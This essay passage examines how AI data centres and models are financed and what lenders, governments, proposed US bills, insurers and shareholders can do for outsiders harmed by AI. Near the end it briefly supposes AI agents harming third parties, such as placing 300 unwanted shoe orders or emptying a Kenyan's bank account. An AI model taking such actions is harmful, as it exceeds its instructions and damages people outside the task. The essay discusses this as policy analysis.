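The largest cloud and AI companies still pay for most of their building themselves. IESE Insight, a business school publication, reports that forecasts of their 2026 capital spending rose from $296 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $690 billion by mid-May 2026, which is nearly all the cash their operations were expected to bring in. In October, Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion.

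Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, estimates that the 2026 total is about $786 billion, with companies covering around 60% from their own cash and 22% with ordinary corporate bonds. The other 18%, about $140 billion, comes through private lenders and special companies whose debts don't appear in the parent's accounts. This is only one estimate, but it suggests that less than a fifth of the funding resembles a dam loan.

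A special-purpose company owns Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, and took on $27 billion of debt to pay for it. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025). Meta rents the site for 20 years and gave investors a guarantee in case it leaves early, according to The Star's *Meta seeks data centre financing for AI deal* (2025). Meta is using nearly the same structure for a $12 billion deal in El Paso, Texas, which Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* calls "project finance dressed for AI".

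These deals resemble project finance because investors expect the site's rent to repay them and could demand the same covenants as a dam's lender. But the lenders are different. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that these companies commonly sell their debt privately to investors. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of Hyperion's bonds. The Principles bind only institutions that have signed them, though banks provide credit lines to some of these companies, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

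| Source of money | Example | Do the Principles apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cash | Most building by the largest companies | No |
| Sale of shares | OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, announced in 2025 | No |
| General bonds or credit lines | OpenAI's $4 billion credit line of 2024 | No |
| Lease | Meta's lease at Hyperion | No |
| Loan secured on equipment | A loan to buy processors | No |
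| Special company that sells bonds | Hyperion | Only to signatories that lend to it |
| Special company that borrows from banks | The New Mexico campus tied to Oracle | Yes, for signatories |

Training and releasing a model usually falls under the first three rows. Lenders don't depend on that particular model's revenue for repayment, and the finished model has no location that a bank could inspect. OpenAI's credit line came from nine banks, including HSBC, Santander and SMBC, which had all signed the Principles. Because the money was for general purposes, the Principles didn't require them to assess how OpenAI's models might affect outsiders.

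The banks were still free to ask, since signatories may apply the framework to other products. For example, a covenant could require a developer to notify injured outsiders within 72 hours. But a developer with many willing investors has little reason to accept such a covenant from a bank.

### The Papua LNG complaint

Even where the Principles apply, each bank enforces its own compliance. In December 2025 six organisations tested this with a complaint about Papua LNG, a planned gas project in Papua New Guinea. The project would include a 320-kilometre pipeline and affect about 12,700 people, most of them Indigenous. The French company TotalEnergies was leading it, and the Japanese bank MUFG was reportedly its financial adviser.

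Jubilee Australia Research Centre's *Complaint to Equator Principles Limited regarding the Papua LNG project* (2025) alleges that the project falls short of six of the ten Principles: those on impact assessment, applicable standards, management plans, consultation, grievances and public reporting. The table lists the main allegations and TotalEnergies' replies, which are taken from the complainants' summary in BankTrack's *Civil society complainants' response to TotalEnergies on the Papua LNG project* (2026).

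| Subject | Allegation | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | No plain-language material on the risks, and no sign that people know they can refuse | It designed a consent process in line with international standards, and outside lawyers advise communities |
| Human rights | No full, current assessment is public | It updated its assessment in 2025, but has not published it |
| Climate | No risk assessment is public | It carried one out, but has not published it |
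| Resettlement | No plan for a hamlet of 42 people, 700 metres from the planned gas plant | The families will get "specific resettlement measures" |

The replies may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check two of them without the documents. The complainants also suspect that TotalEnergies hires the lawyers who advise the communities.

The complaint had a legal weakness because no signatory was known to have lent money yet. As an adviser, MUFG only had to explain the Principles, ask the client to confirm that it would follow them, and guide it through the steps. The complainants filed early because a bank has the most influence before it lends.

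The Equator Principles have no central complaints body, so the Papua LNG complainants used a channel that BankTrack had set up. A representative of the Principles replied that the organisation couldn't handle complaints linked to financial services, according to BankTrack's *Equator Principles' failure to consider Papua LNG complaint reinforces need for accountability* (2026). The organisation disclosed only that it had forwarded the complaint to the bank concerned, apparently MUFG, which also leads the training of other signatories.

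By February 2026, 29 banks and export credit agencies had ruled out financing the project. BankTrack's *Almost 30 banks turn their back on TotalEnergies' Papua LNG project* (2026) gives the details:

- Fifteen had refused before the complaint. One of them, Crédit Agricole, had given up its role as the project's financial adviser in 2024.
- Twelve, including ING and Standard Bank, refused in writing after the complainants contacted them.
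- Two sent no substantive answer, but their existing policies excluded the project.

The complaint can therefore explain at most 12 of the 29 refusals, and probably fewer. Some of the 12 may never have considered lending; NWB Bank, for instance, mainly serves the Dutch public sector. Others may already have had climate policies that ruled out new gas projects, as several of the earlier refusers did. The complainants' letters gave all 12 a reason to state their position publicly. Such statements are useful to communities, but they are weaker evidence that pressure can move a bank than a bank abandoning a deal it wanted. Crédit Agricole's withdrawal is better evidence, but it came more than a year before the complaint.

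The campaigners' count had risen to 32 by November, according to The Straits Times' *ExxonMobil urged to rethink Papua New Guinea gas project* (2026). Meanwhile, the project has moved forward, with ExxonMobil agreeing to take over as operator and a final decision due in December. In 2025, TotalEnergies said that seven export credit agencies and more than 30 commercial banks were interested in financing the project, Argus Media reported.

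### When one funder refuses

Borrowers have often replaced reluctant lenders. In 2020 about 30 lenders agreed to provide $15.4 billion for Mozambique LNG, another TotalEnergies project, but an armed insurgency then stopped the project for several years. When the partners decided to restart, the British and Dutch export credit agencies had not reconfirmed their support. The partners went ahead without them and covered the missing 10% or so with more of their own money, according to TotalEnergies' *Mozambique LNG*. That was roughly $1.5 billion, and replacing all 30 lenders would have been much harder.

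A parent company can also borrow in its own name and spend the money where it likes. Campaigners against the East African Crude Oil Pipeline allege that banks which had publicly distanced themselves from the project later helped TotalEnergies, its main backer, sell €1.5 billion of bonds (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *StopEACOP coalition alleges that banks that had publicly distanced themselves from the*). They call this back-door funding because TotalEnergies could spend the money on the pipeline, but that doesn't prove it did.

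AI companies have even more alternatives to bank loans, but these can be more expensive. Private lenders typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks for data centre construction, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. That is $15 million to $20 million a year on a $1 billion loan, so a bank could impose conditions costing, say, $5 million a year and still be cheaper. This gives banks some room to protect a data centre's neighbours, but little power over a company like Meta, which accepts higher interest to keep debt off its balance sheet.

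Banks could close many of these gaps by jointly refusing finance, but the Equator signatories have ruled out collective boycotts because of competition law, a constraint that governments don't face.

### Governments as customers and lenders

Governments can put conditions in the contracts under which they buy AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, which the order calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Each contract must require the supplier to pay for removing the model if the agency cancels over a breach of these terms. This works much like a loan covenant. But the order protects the government's idea of a neutral model and doesn't cover harm to people outside the contract.

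Canada's rules are closer to what outsiders need. Since 2020, federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people have had to assess its impact beforehand, tell those people about it and explain how to challenge the result. A job applicant rejected by a department would at least know that software was involved. But the duties apply to the department, and a private employer can buy the same model without having to meet them.

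Development banks could enforce such standards on the AI projects they fund. In 2025 the IFC agreed to lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in Africa, and the Performance Standards apply to that loan. A development bank could also require a borrower that deploys an AI model to look for harm to its customers and to outsiders. The bank's board might still decide that the standards don't cover those people, as the IFC's board did with the Cambodian borrowers.

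Export credit agencies may be better placed to enforce such standards. Another American order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to support exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models. An export credit agency is a public lender, and if it finances one of these packages, it could set conditions for the model as well as the data centre. The Equator Principles would be only a partial basis for those conditions, because they can cover a bank's loan to the foreign buyer but exclude credit that the exporter gives the buyer. Governments also use these agencies to win sales for their own companies, so an agency with strict conditions would be under pressure to relax them.

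### The bills before Congress

A law could bind developers regardless of how they raised money. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

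| Proposal | What sets it apart | What it might do for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Protect them if the regulator blocks a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Give them a public body that can refuse, as a dam's lender can |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Give them a claim for compensation |

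The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act matters most to people who have already been harmed. They could bring a claim without waiting for a bank to enforce a loan covenant, and they would keep that claim after the developer repaid the loan.

The shop owner could argue that 300 orders for one pair of shoes were an unintended action against a third party. The job applicant would have more trouble, because the model scored the CV as the employer had asked. The patient's claim might depend on whether a court treats omitting an allergy as an action. All three would still have to pay to sue and find out whose model was involved, so liability would work better alongside a complaints body.

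Developers can reasonably object that they don't control everything users do with a model. Full liability for users' misconduct might also drive out small companies, while the largest could pay the claims and survive. The draft partly addresses these objections by focusing on unintended actions, which go beyond the model's instructions. But it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

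None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could go further. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It might prevent some future harm, but it would not help a shop that today's agents have already disrupted.

### Insurers and shareholders

Liability would also give insurers a reason to set conditions. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer that kept no logs or gave agents unrestricted internet access.

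So far, some insurers have tried to avoid AI risks rather than set standards for covering them. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers have few records from which to price the harm an AI agent might do, whereas boiler inspectors could measure pressure and count past explosions. An exclusion may make a small clinic hesitate to use a model, but a developer with billions in the bank can manage without the policy.

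Shareholders have less power than their ownership suggests. In 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37% of the vote and failed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls around 61% of the votes, so the other shareholders together couldn't outvote him.

Securities law helps mainly by punishing false statements. In March 2024 two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. A listed developer that hid a serious incident might face a much larger case. But the law protects investors. If a developer truthfully told them that its agents harm other people, the law would not require it to compensate those people.

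### Moving to another country

A developer can avoid one country's rules by going elsewhere, just as a borrower can change banks. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer EU users its next models that handle both images and text, because it found the regulators unpredictable. It then released the models only outside the EU. Governments that want data centres may also hesitate to set strict conditions.

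A developer can replace one bank's loan with another's more easily than it can replace the customers it would lose by leaving Europe. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 to get Italy to lift its block. The European Union can therefore ask a lot of developers. Malawi has far fewer paying users, so a developer might barely notice if the country barred its model.

People in such countries may depend on courts where the developer is based. The Kenyan whose bank account an American AI agent emptied could benefit from the SAFE AI Act only if its liability rule covered harm abroad. The fishers at Mundra lost in Washington because the courts found that their case was based on conduct in India. The Kenyan might have a stronger argument, since the developer may have trained, tested and run the agent in California.
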